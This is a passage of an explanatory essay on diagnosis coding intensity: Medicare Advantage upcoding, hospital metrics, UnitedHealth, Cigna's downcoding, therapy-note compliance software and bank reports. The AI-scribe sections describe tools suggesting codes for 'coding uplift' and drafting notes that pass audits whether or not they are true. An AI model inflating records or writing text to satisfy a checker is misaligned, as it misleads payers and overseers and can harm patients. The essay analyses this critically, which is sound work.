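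### Measurements across private Medicare plans

Plaintiffs pick the worst examples, so a lawsuit can't show how common the pattern is. Comparing average scores in private plans and traditional Medicare can't show it either, because the two attract different people.

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, tracked the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a local area as private plans gained market share. If people switch between traditional Medicare and private plans but their recorded illnesses stay the same, the local average doesn't change. If private plans record 10% more illness for the same person and their share grows from 20% to 40%, the average rises by about 2%. Geruso and Layton used such increases to estimate that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare.

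The gap was larger where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated, as they are at Kaiser. Despite the paper's title, the gap measures coding intensity, so it includes true diagnoses that doctors in traditional Medicare left out. Those doctors have less reason to be thorough, since diagnoses don't affect most of their payments.

In its latest official estimate, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that scores for patients in private plans were about 14% higher than for similar patients in traditional Medicare in 2024, and projects a gap of 10% for 2026. The gap is narrowing mainly because Medicare has phased in a new formula that is less sensitive to coding. Medicare also cuts every plan's scores by 5.9%, which still leaves them about 4% too high, at a cost of $22 billion in 2026. A larger cost, $57 billion, comes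 from plans attracting people who cost less than their scores predict, which would happen even if every code were right.

The flat cut has the problem that Frankel and Kartik's model predicts when some writers exaggerate more readily than others. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose coding intensity was below the adjustment, so those plans lost more from the cut than they had gained from intensive coding. Coding intensity at eight insurers averaged more than 20% above traditional Medicare's.

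The industry disputes the size of the problem. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an estimate by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare that the difference in coding is only 1.5% to 2%. MedPAC projects 4% after the cut and 10% before it. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* defends the commission and stresses that it is trying to measure how much more Medicare pays than it would if the same people were in traditional Medicare. That amount doesn't depend on whether the extra diagnoses are true. MedPAC says fuller documentation and fraud both contribute, and that the available data often aren't enough to tell them apart.

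### Hospital results that improved on paper

Extra diagnoses also affect statistics that adjust for how sick patients were. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients return to a hospital within a month, the number expected from their recorded illnesses. If the hospital starts listing more illnesses and the expected number rises to 22, its readmission rate becomes 9% lower than expected, even though the rate itself hasn't changed.

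Medicare began penalising hospitals for high readmission rates at around the same time as a technical change raised the number of diagnoses that fit on an electronic claim from about ten to 25. Ody, Msall and colleagues estimated that allowing for the extra space reduced the apparent fall in adjusted readmissions for the targeted conditions by 48% (*Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, 2019). After they also corrected for different starting rates, the fall was no larger than in comparison groups. Hospitals could have appeared to improve even if every diagnosis they added was true.

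Changes in which diagnosis hospitals listed first made pneumonia mortality appear to fall when it had risen slightly. *Association of Diagnostic Coding With Trends in Hospitalizations and Mortality of Patients With Pneumonia* (Lindenauer, Lagu and colleagues, 2012) used a national sample of American hospital stays. Among patients with pneumonia as the main diagnosis, deaths in hospital fell from 5.8% in 2003 to 4.2% in 2009, after adjustment for age and sex. But hospitals were increasingly recording sepsis as the main diagnosis for very ill patients and listing pneumonia second. Among all pneumonia patients, including those with sepsis or respiratory failure listed first, mortality rose from 8.3% to 8.8%. Payment may have encouraged the relabelling, but so may campaigns that taught doctors to recognise sepsis, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

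### The Senate report on UnitedHealth

In January 2026, the Republican majority's staff on the Senate Judiciary Committee published a report on diagnosis coding at UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer. The report drew on more than 50,000 pages of company documents and described a large workforce for capturing diagnoses, "augmented by artificial intelligence," according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Used ‘Aggressive’ Medicare Strategy* (2026).

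Senator Chuck Grassley, who led the inquiry, says UnitedHealth "appears to be gaming the system". The summary in his office's *Grassley Report Details UnitedHealth’s Record of Appearing to Game the Medicare Advantage System* gives examples of company guidance that set lenient criteria for a diagnosis.

For opioids, the guidance told clinicians to diagnose physical dependence in patients who took prescribed painkillers as directed, if stopping suddenly would cause withdrawal. That diagnosis is accurate as physiology, but the resulting codes can mislead because they also cover moderate and severe opioid use disorder. Anyone who later reads only the code could mistake a patient with a bad back for someone with an addiction.

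Under the guidance, two signs from a list of four, such as memory problems and an abnormal result on a brief test, were generally enough to diagnose dementia. The Alzheimer's Association recommends a full evaluation after a positive screen. Medicare dropped dementia from the payment formula in 2014, partly over fears of upcoding. After Medicare restored it in 2020, new dementia diagnoses in private plans rose by 11.5% relative to traditional Medicare. The timing suggests that payment caused the increase, but it doesn't show that the new diagnoses were wrong. Doctors miss a good deal of early dementia, and the money may have led them to look for it.

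UnitedHealth disagreed with how the committee had described its coding and said government audits had shown "sustained adherence to regulatory standards" (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The documents in the report are much stronger evidence of what UnitedHealth taught its clinicians than of how many patients ended up with a wrong diagnosis.

Much of the argument concerns HouseCalls, a UnitedHealth programme that sends nurse practitioners and other clinicians to members' homes. A government investigation found that home assessments brought private plans $7.5 billion in 2023, of which UnitedHealth received $3.7 billion, according to Healthcare Dive. UnitedHealth Group (2024) had already defended the programme by saying that most diagnoses from home visits don't raise its payments, and that 75% of patients get further primary care in a clinic within 90 days. Neither point is a strong defence, because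 a minority of diagnoses can bring in billions and many older people see a doctor every three months anyway.

UnitedHealth later released FTI Consulting's review of a sample of HouseCalls diagnoses. The company says medical records supported 97% of them, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealth*. That is reassuring about whether coders invented diagnoses, but a clinician can write a doubtful diagnosis into a record, which then supports any code copied from it. Researchers quoted in Kelly's *UHC’s HouseCalls Report Shows Medical Record Support but Ignores Central Question* object that the review doesn't cover what happened to patients after the visit. If a nurse finds serious artery disease and nobody acts on it, either the diagnosis was trivial or the follow-up failed.

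### Were doctors leaving out real illness?

Insurers can reply that traditional Medicare is a poor basis for comparison. Garfinkel's clinic files were full of gaps, and there is no reason to think busy doctors record every chronic illness when they gain nothing by doing so. A prompt that reminds a doctor of a patient's kidney disease could prevent a dangerous prescription. On this view, private plans keep better records, and the "excess" diagnoses are ones that traditional Medicare missed.

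This defence is strongest for aortic atherosclerosis. One Kaiser doctor complained that the condition was "nearly ubiquitous in patients this age". If that is right, the share of patients who really had calcium in the aorta may be closer to 40% than to 2%, and many of Kaiser's records became more complete.

The payments could still be wrong. Medicare bases its payment for a diagnosis on the costs of patients who have the code in traditional Medicare, where doctors recorded this one in about 2% of patients, presumably the more serious cases. At $2,800 each, two such patients in every hundred add $5,600. If an insurer records the condition in 40 of the hundred, it collects $112,000 for the same group. If the other 38 cost no more than anyone else, the extra cost averages only about $140 per diagnosed patient. The code stopped identifying people with expensive disease once doctors applied it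 to everyone with a trace of calcium, so Goodhart's law can apply even when every recorded diagnosis is true.

Kaiser's handling of its prevention programme is also hard to reconcile with a wish to correct neglect. Until September 2011, Kaiser automatically enrolled every patient with aortic atherosclerosis in the programme, which aimed to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Doctors worried that a large number of new diagnoses would create a lot of follow-up work. According to the Department of Justice, managers then ended automatic enrolment but kept pressing for the diagnosis. Leaving mild cases out of the programme may have been medically sound, but it is hard to argue that a finding too minor to need follow-up had affected care at the visit.

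Several kinds of evidence could separate corrected neglect from recording for payment:

| Evidence | If prompts correct neglect | If prompts follow payment |
|---|---|---|
| Which conditions the software looks for | Any serious one | Only those that pay |
| What happens to wrong codes | Staff remove them too | They stay unless someone complains |
| Fresh examination of a random sample | Confirms most added diagnoses | Fails to confirm many |
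| Care after the diagnosis | Tests, treatment or monitoring | Little change |
| When a code stops paying | Doctors go on recording it | It fades and paid substitutes appear |

The Kaiser complaint strongly suggests that payment drove the choice of conditions and the switch away from hypoxia. The evidence on wrong codes is mixed. Kaiser eventually deleted more than 10,000 diagnoses from the Colorado project, but the government says it left similar ones elsewhere untouched. According to Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, a former UnitedHealth finance director alleges in a continuing lawsuit that the company searched charts for codes to add while ignoring inaccurate ones.

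A fresh examination is the most direct test of whether a patient has the diagnosed illness. Radiologists could re-read a random sample of x-rays without knowing which had led to a query, and clinicians could weigh and examine patients newly diagnosed with cachexia. To learn whether the queries help patients, an insurer could send them for a random half of the people its software flags and compare the two groups a year later.

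A cheaper way to check whether the added diagnoses mean the same thing as the old ones is to compare patients whose doctors recorded a diagnosis unprompted with patients whose doctors added it after a query. The formula predicts a certain extra cost for each diagnosis, so if the illness is equally severe in both groups, they should cost about the same the following year. If the prompted group cost much less, that would mean doctors had begun using the same code for healthier people. Insurers already have the claims and query logs they would need.

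## Whether AI documentation tools record more truth or only higher codes

Kaiser's queries often reached doctors weeks or months after a visit. An AI scribe can suggest a diagnosis and write the text that supports it before the doctor signs the note. Hospitals say the new notes finally show how much work doctors do, while insurers say they are paying more for the same care. Billing data leave little doubt that codes have risen, but they are much less clear on whether the added codes are true or how much of the rise AI caused.

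### From the conversation to the bill

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes how one AI scribe, Abridge, works at a large academic hospital network. Abridge drafts the note from the transcript of the visit, but also from earlier notes, existing diagnoses and the diagnosis entered for the current visit. The doctor can't edit the transcript, but can highlight a sentence in the draft to see the passage it is based on, then revise and sign the note.

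Abridge also compares the draft with the transcript and rewrites or removes claims that the transcript doesn't support. In the company's own tests, this check caught 97% of invented statements, against 82% for GPT-4o. The check has an advantage over graders that read only the finished note because it uses some evidence from the visit. But the transcript records only speech. If the family doctor does the filament test in silence, the transcript contains no finding, and if the doctor says "reduced sensation in both feet" without testing, the transcript still supports that statement.

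Some AI scribes also suggest codes. *Everyone agrees AI scribes are increasing health care costs* (Trang, 2026) gives an example from Bobby DuPre, a rheumatologist and medical information officer at FMOL Health in Louisiana. The software detects that a doctor and patient discussed a urinary tract infection that is missing from the visit's diagnoses. It offers to add the diagnosis, along with an assessment and plan based on the conversation. The hospital then sends a claim to the insurer, whose software evaluates it.

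The doctor still decides which suggestions to accept, whether the draft is right, and what to say aloud, which matters more than it used to. DuPre now summarises each visit aloud for both the patient and the scribe, and says this helps patients bring up things he missed. Speaking for the scribe also gives doctors a new way to adapt to a grader, since they can learn to say what the software requires, as others learned to type it.

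In Aslim and colleagues' data, doctors kept the AI note in 29% of sessions and left an average of 83% of the AI text in those notes unaltered. Both shares grew with experience. Aslim and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors had learned to work with the tool. It could also mean that doctors had stopped checking carefully, and the study has no count of the errors they missed.

Hospitals have a financial reason to want more from scribes than saved time. A researcher at KLAS, a firm that evaluates health software, told Trang that in 2023 a hospital executive called scribes "magic" and said they had brought the joy back to medicine. The executive now says she needs them to provide "coding uplift", meaning higher payment for the same kind of visit.

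### More anemia codes, few more transfusions

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Blue Health Intelligence, a company that analyses claims for Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. The study covers hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 and looks closely at acute posthemorrhagic anemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding, in women giving birth. Coding this diagnosis can move a stay into a higher payment tier. Serious cases often need a blood transfusion, which shows up reliably in claims.

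| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| All hospitals: anemia code | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| All hospitals: transfusion | 1.0% | 1.1% |

In the fast-growing hospitals, 8.3 more women in every hundred had the code, but only 0.4 more had a transfusion. Serious bleeding is unlikely to have tripled there while barely changing elsewhere.

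The two groups differ partly because of how Wennberg and colleagues formed them. A hospital counted as fast-growing if its share of anemia codes grew by more than 30%, so the first group was bound to show growth. Hospitals that started low could also reach the cut-off more easily. A hospital at 3% qualified by adding one percentage point, while a hospital at 9% had to add almost three. Some of the hospitals that started low had probably been leaving real anemia off their bills, and others may have had an unusually low count when the study began. The figures for all hospitals, which don't depend on the grouping, show a smaller rise in anemia codes, but transfusions hardly changed there either.

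Catching up could explain about half of the growth. If the fast growers had merely been recording too little anemia, their rate might have risen from 4.0% to around the other hospitals' 8.2% and stopped. It rose to 12.3%, although they gave transfusions to almost the same share of women as the others did. Unless the other hospitals were still missing a lot of anemia, something besides catching up contributed to the growth.

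One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system that was among the largest outliers in the country. The system had coded anemia in 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. Working with its own obstetrician, the insurer found that fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is the study's strongest evidence that many codes were wrong, but it comes from an extreme case and from the party that pays the bills, and the published account omits the number of charts and the criteria. Some of the increase may still reflect fuller recording. If the audited cases were typical, valid diagnoses could make up as much as 4.7% of admissions, more than the system coded in 2022.

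The link to AI is the weakest part of the study, because Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals in their data used AI. They rely instead on surveys, press releases from software companies and the timing of the increase. The timing is not conclusive, because Kaiser's diagnoses of aortic atherosclerosis also rose steeply with ordinary searches and queries.

The evidence also doesn't fully support their cost estimate. Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and they attribute about a fifth of that rise to more intensive coding "without a corresponding increase in care provided". They calculate this kind of figure by comparing actual costs with what the insurers would have paid if the share of complex stays had not changed. This method counts every additional complex stay, including those of patients who really were sicker. They published a comparison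 of coding with treatment only for anemia in maternity care, where the extra cost was about $22 million.

### Comparing a diagnosis with its treatment

Insurers can use the claims they already have, without notes or recordings, to check whether a diagnosis has become more common while its usual treatment has not. If so, the patients probably haven't changed. This pattern is good evidence that coding has drifted, but it can't distinguish fuller recording from gaming.

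In 2022, a hospital might have given iron tablets to a woman who was moderately anemic after giving birth, but left the anemia off the bill. In 2025, it might give a similar woman the same tablets and code the anemia. Neither woman had a transfusion, and the second record is more accurate than the first.

The documentation specialist Cheryl Ericson makes a related objection in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*. Official rules let a hospital report an additional diagnosis if it required evaluation, tests, treatment, extra nursing or a longer stay, so heavy bleeding after birth can qualify without a transfusion. Ericson adds that doctors first treat such bleeding with fluids and drugs that make the womb contract, and that safety campaigns may have taught staff to recognise it more often.

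Ericson is right about the rules, but the drugs are weak evidence of anemia. They treat the bleeding, and a woman can bleed heavily without becoming anemic. Ericson concedes that some hospitals may report the diagnosis too often and that some consulting companies have "pushed the boundaries". She would not treat a routine daily blood count as grounds for a query, which is a stricter standard than a hospital trying to raise its income might choose.

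In early 2025 the fast-growing hospitals gave transfusions to 1.2% of women. Even if every one of those women had the anemia code, at least 11.1% of admissions had the code without a transfusion, compared with at least 3.2% in 2022. *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement*, a news item from ACDIS, an association of documentation specialists, overstates this by saying that patients with the code "never received a transfusion". Whether the codes were justified depends almost entirely on how anemic the women who weren't transfused were.

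Blood tests could answer that, because a laboratory measures hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, before anyone chooses a code. A hospital would need two percentages from each year:

- **Of the women with low hemoglobin, how many have the code?** This rises if the hospital is recording anemia that it used to leave out.
- **Of the women with the code, how many have low hemoglobin?** This falls if the hospital is adding the code to healthier women.

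AI documentation tools can record more truth and produce higher codes at the same time, and the insurer's audit covers only the higher codes. A hospital that believes its codes are accurate could easily publish figures on both.

Treatment is a useful check partly because nobody has been rewarding doctors for matching it to the codes, but that could change if insurers start to demand treatment as proof. Tinglong Dai, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, asks in Trang's article what happens if doctors then provide inappropriate care to justify a higher bill. A hospital could also order extra blood counts, which are cheap and would help to satisfy the coding rules. Changing care to fit the codes is the second half of Campbell's law, and it would be worse for patients than a wrong code because treatments such as transfusions carry medical risks.

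### Visit levels at six health systems

Outpatient billing has also shifted toward higher codes. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by about 12 to 20 points for new patients. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80%.

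Most of the study period came before AI scribes, although the title suggests that the increase followed them. Trilliant Health says that adoption sped up only in the last two years or so. The study had no comparison group of systems without scribes, and the rules for choosing a visit level changed in 2021.

An earlier Trilliant analysis, which the study cites, can roughly substitute for the missing comparison. Across physician offices, the share of visits billed at level 4 for established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That rise is close to the smallest increase among the six systems, though it covers one year fewer and excludes level 5. Much of the growth at those systems would probably have happened without scribes.

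The part of the study that starts in 2021 is less affected by the rule change, though doctors may still have been adjusting to it. From 2021 to 2024, high-level billing for established patients rose in every diagnosis category. The largest rise, from 46.6% to 62.9%, was in a category that includes check-ups and other visits without a current illness. Why those visits became so much more complex on paper is worth investigating.

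Trilliant Health thinks the most likely explanation is that doctors used to bill for less work than they did, because they documented it poorly or feared fraud charges, and that software now applies the rules correctly. It considers fraud unlikely because that would take a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or their suppliers. But fraud doesn't require a conspiracy. At Kaiser, small additions by thousands of doctors were enough. Unrelated hospitals can also buy similar software, and Trilliant Health accepts that some suppliers advertise it as a way to maximise payment. Trilliant Health's research chief, Allison Oakes, says in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* that the tools may be "pushing the envelope a little bit", depending on how they are tuned.

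Trilliant Health also proposes that insurers who suspect a code is false compare it with the scribe's recording, which would be a much better test than Trilliant's own data. But the recording may be gone by then. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps audio and transcripts for 30 days. GAO also says there are few independent studies of how accurate these tools are.

### Before and after a doctor gets a scribe

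Following the same doctors over time is a better way to measure how AI scribes affect billing. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco who started using a scribe with 867 who did not. The study covered 1.2 million visits from January 2023 to April 2025 and measured billed work in relative value units (RVUs), the points that Medicare's fee schedule assigns to each service.

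Doctors with a scribe billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than doctors without one, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates, and had 0.80 more visits a week. According to UCSF, these were increases of 5.8% and 2.8%, so roughly half of the extra billing came from more visits and half from billing more for each visit. The statistical model adjusted for the length of the visit and the patient's recorded illnesses over the previous year, so a change in patients is a less likely explanation for the higher billing per visit.

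Insurers did not refuse a larger share of claims. UCSF's announcement says this suggests that the notes met insurers' standards, and that the gains came without loss of documentation quality. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow, because an insurer that pays a claim has usually not checked it against the visit. Insurers are also less likely to refuse a claim over a well-written false finding than over a carelessly written true one. Holmgren and colleagues more cautiously say that further research has to establish whether the extra RVUs reflect more services, more accurate coding or upcoding. The doctors also chose whether to use a scribe, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't in ways the data don't show.

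Aslim and colleagues had a stronger design, because the network gave 1,868 doctors access at different times without telling them the exact date in advance. After getting access, doctors had five or six more appointments a month and about three more visits at level 4 or 5. Their billed work rose by about 35 units a month, counting only the part of each RVU that pays for the doctor's own effort. The paper reports this increase as 21% of the earlier average of 226.8, but 35 is about 15% of 226.8.

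The reported changes in visits also seem too small to produce 35 units. For an established patient, a visit at level 5, the highest level, is worth 2.80 units and one at level 3 is worth 1.30. Six extra level 5 visits would add about 17 units, and raising three existing visits from level 3 to level 5 would add 4.5. Unless the estimates are off, the remaining 13 or so must come from something else, such as procedures or new patients.

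According to the paper's summary, the shift to higher levels "reflects care that was actually delivered rather than an increase in coding intensity". The study has no independent measure of care to support this, such as test results or a comparison of recordings with bills. The results section offers a more cautious explanation, that doctors may have been billing too little before or may have used the time they saved to take on harder cases. Billing more for the same visit is still an increase in coding intensity, even if the new level is correct.

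Software companies report larger gains than the UCSF study does. Suki, which sells a scribe, says it can add $1,688 per user per month, more than six times the UCSF figure of about $254. Customers who agree to appear in a company's marketing are likely to be the ones who did well. RheumNow's *Modest benefits AI scribes EHR documentation* reports a comparison of over 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians, which found only $167 a month in extra revenue from additional visits.

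Randomised trials have so far produced more evidence about doctors' working lives than about their billing. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual methods for two months. One scribe reduced the time spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the usual methods, and both may have eased burnout. Doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", but they could report only the errors they noticed.

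A trial at the University of Wisconsin addressed billing more directly. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) covers 6,110 notes by 66 clinicians, half of them written with AI. Professional coders set the standard for how well each note matched the final billing diagnosis. Notes written with AI averaged 6.87 out of 10, and the others averaged 5.94. This analysis compared notes rather than the trial's randomized groups, so clinicians may have used the AI scribe for visits that were easier to document.

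A better match between note and bill is useful to an auditor, but both can be wrong in the same way. The trial also used Abridge, which at Aslim and colleagues' network reads the current visit diagnosis before it drafts the note. If the Wisconsin version did the same, some of the agreement may arise because the software already had the diagnosis when it drafted the note. The missing test would have coders assign codes to randomly chosen visits from the recordings alone, then compare those codes with what the hospital billed with and without a scribe.

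### What hospitals and insurers each claim

The two sides agree more in private than they do in public. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, brought together hospital, insurance, technology and government leaders in January 2026. According to PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), insurers described an immediate rise in coding intensity when hospitals switched on AI tools. PHTI concludes that the tools are raising medical spending, and that more intensive coding raises spending even when it is accurate.

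The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claim about AI "unsubstantiated" and says codes have risen because patients are older and sicker, simpler cases have moved out of hospitals, and coding rules have changed. It also accuses insurers of inconsistency, because they tell investors and the government that their members are sicker when that raises their own payments.

The accusation of inconsistency is fair, given the record of private Medicare plans, but it has no bearing on whether hospital codes are accurate. The evidence that patients are sicker is weaker than it looks. AHA cites a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 and describes the index as a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is an average of payment weights that depend on the diagnoses hospitals code, so more intensive coding raises it even if the patients are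 the same.

An ageing population also can't explain why anemia codes tripled among women giving birth at some hospitals and barely moved at others. It more plausibly explains part of the slow, general rise in visit levels. Both sides could make a better case with evidence from outside the billing codes, such as laboratory values or repeat examinations.

### Automatic downcoding at Cigna

Some insurers have responded by lowering the codes. Since 1 October 2025, Cigna has had a policy of paying for some level 4 and 5 visits as though they were one level lower when the "encounter criteria on the claim" don't support the higher level (policy quoted in American Medical Association, 2025). A Cigna spokesperson told Trang that the average difference is $50 a visit.

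Cigna's downcoding software reviews the claim without the medical record. *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups* (Cantrell, 2025) says the software uses the main diagnosis and other information on the claim. It applies to doctors whom Cigna believes consistently bill high levels without diagnoses to match. Cigna identifies them by comparing 12 months of their claims with those of their peers, according to the Michigan State Medical Society's *Despite physician pushback, Cigna's new downcoding policy went into effect*. A doctor who disagrees can appeal by faxing the patient's record, according to ACAAI's *Changes are coming to Cigna's code review policies*. If the record supports the original level, Cigna pays the difference.

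Reports conflict on how widely the policy applies. *Cigna temporarily pauses downcoding policy*, from the sleep doctors' association AASM, describes a general pause from the day the policy was due to start. Becker's ASC's *Cigna in the headlines* reports a delay for only one type of plan in California, and the trade newsletter DecisionHealth's *After Cigna's downcoding policy, monitor claims and other payers* (2026) describes the policy as in effect. A limited pause is more likely, because in April 2026 Maryland's insurance regulator ordered Cigna to stop automatic downcoding there and fined it $80,000. Under the order, an insurer has to formally dispute a claim and request the records, according to ADA News' *Maryland orders Cigna to stop automatic downcoding, issues $80,000 fine*.

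Cigna told ADA News that the policy affects about 1% of its in-network physicians. ACR's *CMS NCD Updates and Coding Revisions* gave an earlier estimate of 3% of providers. Many doctors beyond those directly affected may change how they bill to stay off the list. Several other insurers have paused or withdrawn similar policies after doctors and regulators objected, according to PHTI. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

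### What downcoding makes worth writing

Suppose a patient like the woman with diabetes has private insurance, and her visit properly counts as level 4 because the doctor had to weigh several possible causes of the tingling. The doctor's note explains this well, but the claim lists type 2 diabetes without complications. An insurer's program that checks only the claim may treat the visit as routine and pay for level 3, though it might pay for level 4 if the claim listed diabetic nerve damage. Cigna hasn't published its exact criteria, so this is a guess. But a grader that relies on the diagnosis gives doctors a reason to choose the more serious one when they are uncertain, and no immediate credit for explaining the uncertainty.

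The note matters again if the doctor appeals. *CIGNA E/M Policy Change*, by the coding consultancy KZA, recommends listing each activity and the total time. Its model sentence begins "This encounter took 45 minutes" and then names the examination, the scan the doctor reviewed and the counselling. A doctor who spent 45 minutes on these things has good reason to say so, but a template or scribe can easily put the same sentence in every note, whether or not it is true. For many small practices, a $50 difference won't be worth the staff time an appeal takes, so some correct codes will stay lowered.

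Comparing doctors with their peers identifies those who bill more than their colleagues, so it can single out a specialist whose patients really are more complicated. It would also miss a general rise in billing. If every doctor in a region got a scribe and billed 10% more high-level visits, none of them would stand out from the others.

Insurers can respond to a general rise in codes by cutting what they pay for each level, which PHTI's participants generally supported and the economists Trang interviewed expect. That would remove the extra cost even if nobody worked out which codes were accurate. It would also hurt doctors who don't use the tools, because they would be paid the lower rate without having raised their codes. PHTI notes that hospitals without the tools tend to be small, rural or independent. Doctors without the tools who had always billed accurately would then have a strong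 reason to start using them, whether or not they made the notes more accurate.

Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, recommend that hospitals switch off automatic acceptance of suggested diagnoses and compare a random sample of recordings with the signed notes. They also want insurers to publish their criteria for downcoding and let doctors appeal. Of these measures, only the comparison with recordings would catch a false statement in a well-written note. It would miss findings that a doctor spoke aloud without examining the patient, and it depends on keeping the audio long enough for somebody to listen to it.

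## Compliance software in therapy, banking and call centres

A laboratory can check an anemia code, but psychotherapy is mostly talk, and the therapist's note is often the only account of it. American insurers rely on that note when they pay for a session, and they may demand the money back (a "clawback") if it lacks a required element. Clinics have therefore begun to buy software that checks notes before an insurer does. Banks, call centres and security teams can buy similar tools, but there is much less research on how these tools affect records than there is for medical billing.

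### Checking every therapy note

Human auditors used to read a small sample of notes. Eleos, which sells AI software to mental health clinics, describes how this worked at two of its customers. Merakey reviewed 5% to 10% of notes each quarter, mostly at random. GRAND Mental Health in Oklahoma aimed for 10%, but its four full-time auditors managed about 5%, and clinicians could wait six months or more for feedback. If 10 of a therapist's 100 notes have a serious fault, an auditor who reads 5 at random has a 58% chance of missing all 10.

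Eleos's compliance product scans every eligible note daily for six problems. It flags notes that copy earlier text or are nearly empty, and notes that don't adequately describe the techniques the therapist used, the client's progress, the plan for the next session, or the link between the session and the treatment plan.

Brellium, a competitor, checks notes for similar elements, including the client's response to treatment, and also looks for templated language (*AI-Powered Mental Health Compliance Software*). When a note fails, the software sends the clinic "clear instructions" for fixing it, and managers can compare clinicians (*Automate your chart auditing with AI*). On Eleos's podcast, the healthcare lawyer Laura Siclari welcomed dashboards that show employers which clinicians habitually write incomplete, late or copied notes. She also said that clinicians mostly cut corners because they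 are overbooked and catching up late at night. A flag gives these clinicians another task, so they have good reason to choose the quickest fix that clears it.

Suppose a therapist spends most of an hour listening to a man whose wife has just died, and the software flags the note for a missing intervention. If the therapist also taught the man a breathing exercise and forgot to mention it, adding it makes the note more complete. If the man made one remark about guilt and the therapist answered it kindly, the therapist might now record this as "cognitive restructuring of guilt", the name of a formal technique. The therapist could also make up an exercise. Relabelling is easier here than with a foot examination because whether a kind answer counts as a technique is partly a matter of interpretation, which even a recording of the session might not settle.

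Checking every note also strengthens the incentive to include the right phrase, because the phrase now makes a difference every time instead of the one time in twenty that an auditor read the note. In the earlier model of overstatement, this amounts to a much larger reward.

### What a rise in passing notes shows

Cerebral, an online mental health provider, began using Brellium in December 2023. Siwicki's *Mental health provider drastically reduces chart audit time with help from AI* reports an "81% improvement in meeting critical insurance criteria" within six months and an 8% rise in clinicians' average audit scores between March and June 2024. The figures come from the company, and the article cites no outside check.

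The larger figure means little without a starting level. An 81% improvement could mean that the failure rate fell from 10% to about 2%, or that the pass rate rose from 50% to about 90%. The article also leaves out who measured the starting level. If Cerebral's human auditors measured it, some of the improvement could come from the change of grader.

As in the NYU Langone programme, the same software prompts clinicians to add material and checks whether they added it. An increase in notes that pass is good evidence that clinicians, or the tools that draft their notes, followed the instructions, but weak evidence about what happened in the sessions.

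Brellium advertises that no insurer has reclaimed money over the documentation in notes Brellium has certified, and it promises to pay if an insurer does so over a requirement Brellium approved. That promise gives Brellium a strong reason to match insurers' criteria, but a note can meet those criteria without being true.

Software increasingly writes the notes as well. The National Council, a trade association and Eleos partner, says in *Welcoming Eleos Health* that Eleos's drafting tool fills in more than 70% of a progress note's content. Upheal (2026) announced that its software would draft notes from therapy sessions and Brellium would audit them before billing. If a draft already includes an intervention, a response and a plan, the pass rate can rise without any change in how the therapist works or writes.

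Clinics could, with clients' consent, compare a random sample of session recordings with the notes, as Dai and colleagues recommend for medical visits. No independent study of this kind appears to exist. The evidence on therapy consists of companies' own figures, and the idea that therapists relabel or invent techniques to clear flags is an inference.

### Why banks might report too much

Bank reports can lose value even when every sentence in them is true. An American bank that suspects a customer of laundering money must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. The report includes a narrative of who did what, when, where and how.

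The economist Előd Takáts, in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), examined what happens when the government punishes only missed reports. In his model, a bank watches for a warning sign of money laundering that is usually right but sometimes wrong. The government fines the bank if investigators prove laundering in a transfer it didn't report, but the only penalty for a needless report is the effort of filing it. The bank can't tell investigators how strongly it suspects a transfer, so they learn only whether it filed a report.

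Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, 10 of which launder money. A warning sign appears in 9 of those 10, and also in 99 of the 990 legitimate transfers.

| What the bank reports | Reports | Laundering cases among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only transfers with the warning sign | 108 | 9 | 8.3% |
| Every transfer | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The bank gains by reporting a transfer when

cost of a report < chance it is laundering × chance investigators would uncover it × fine

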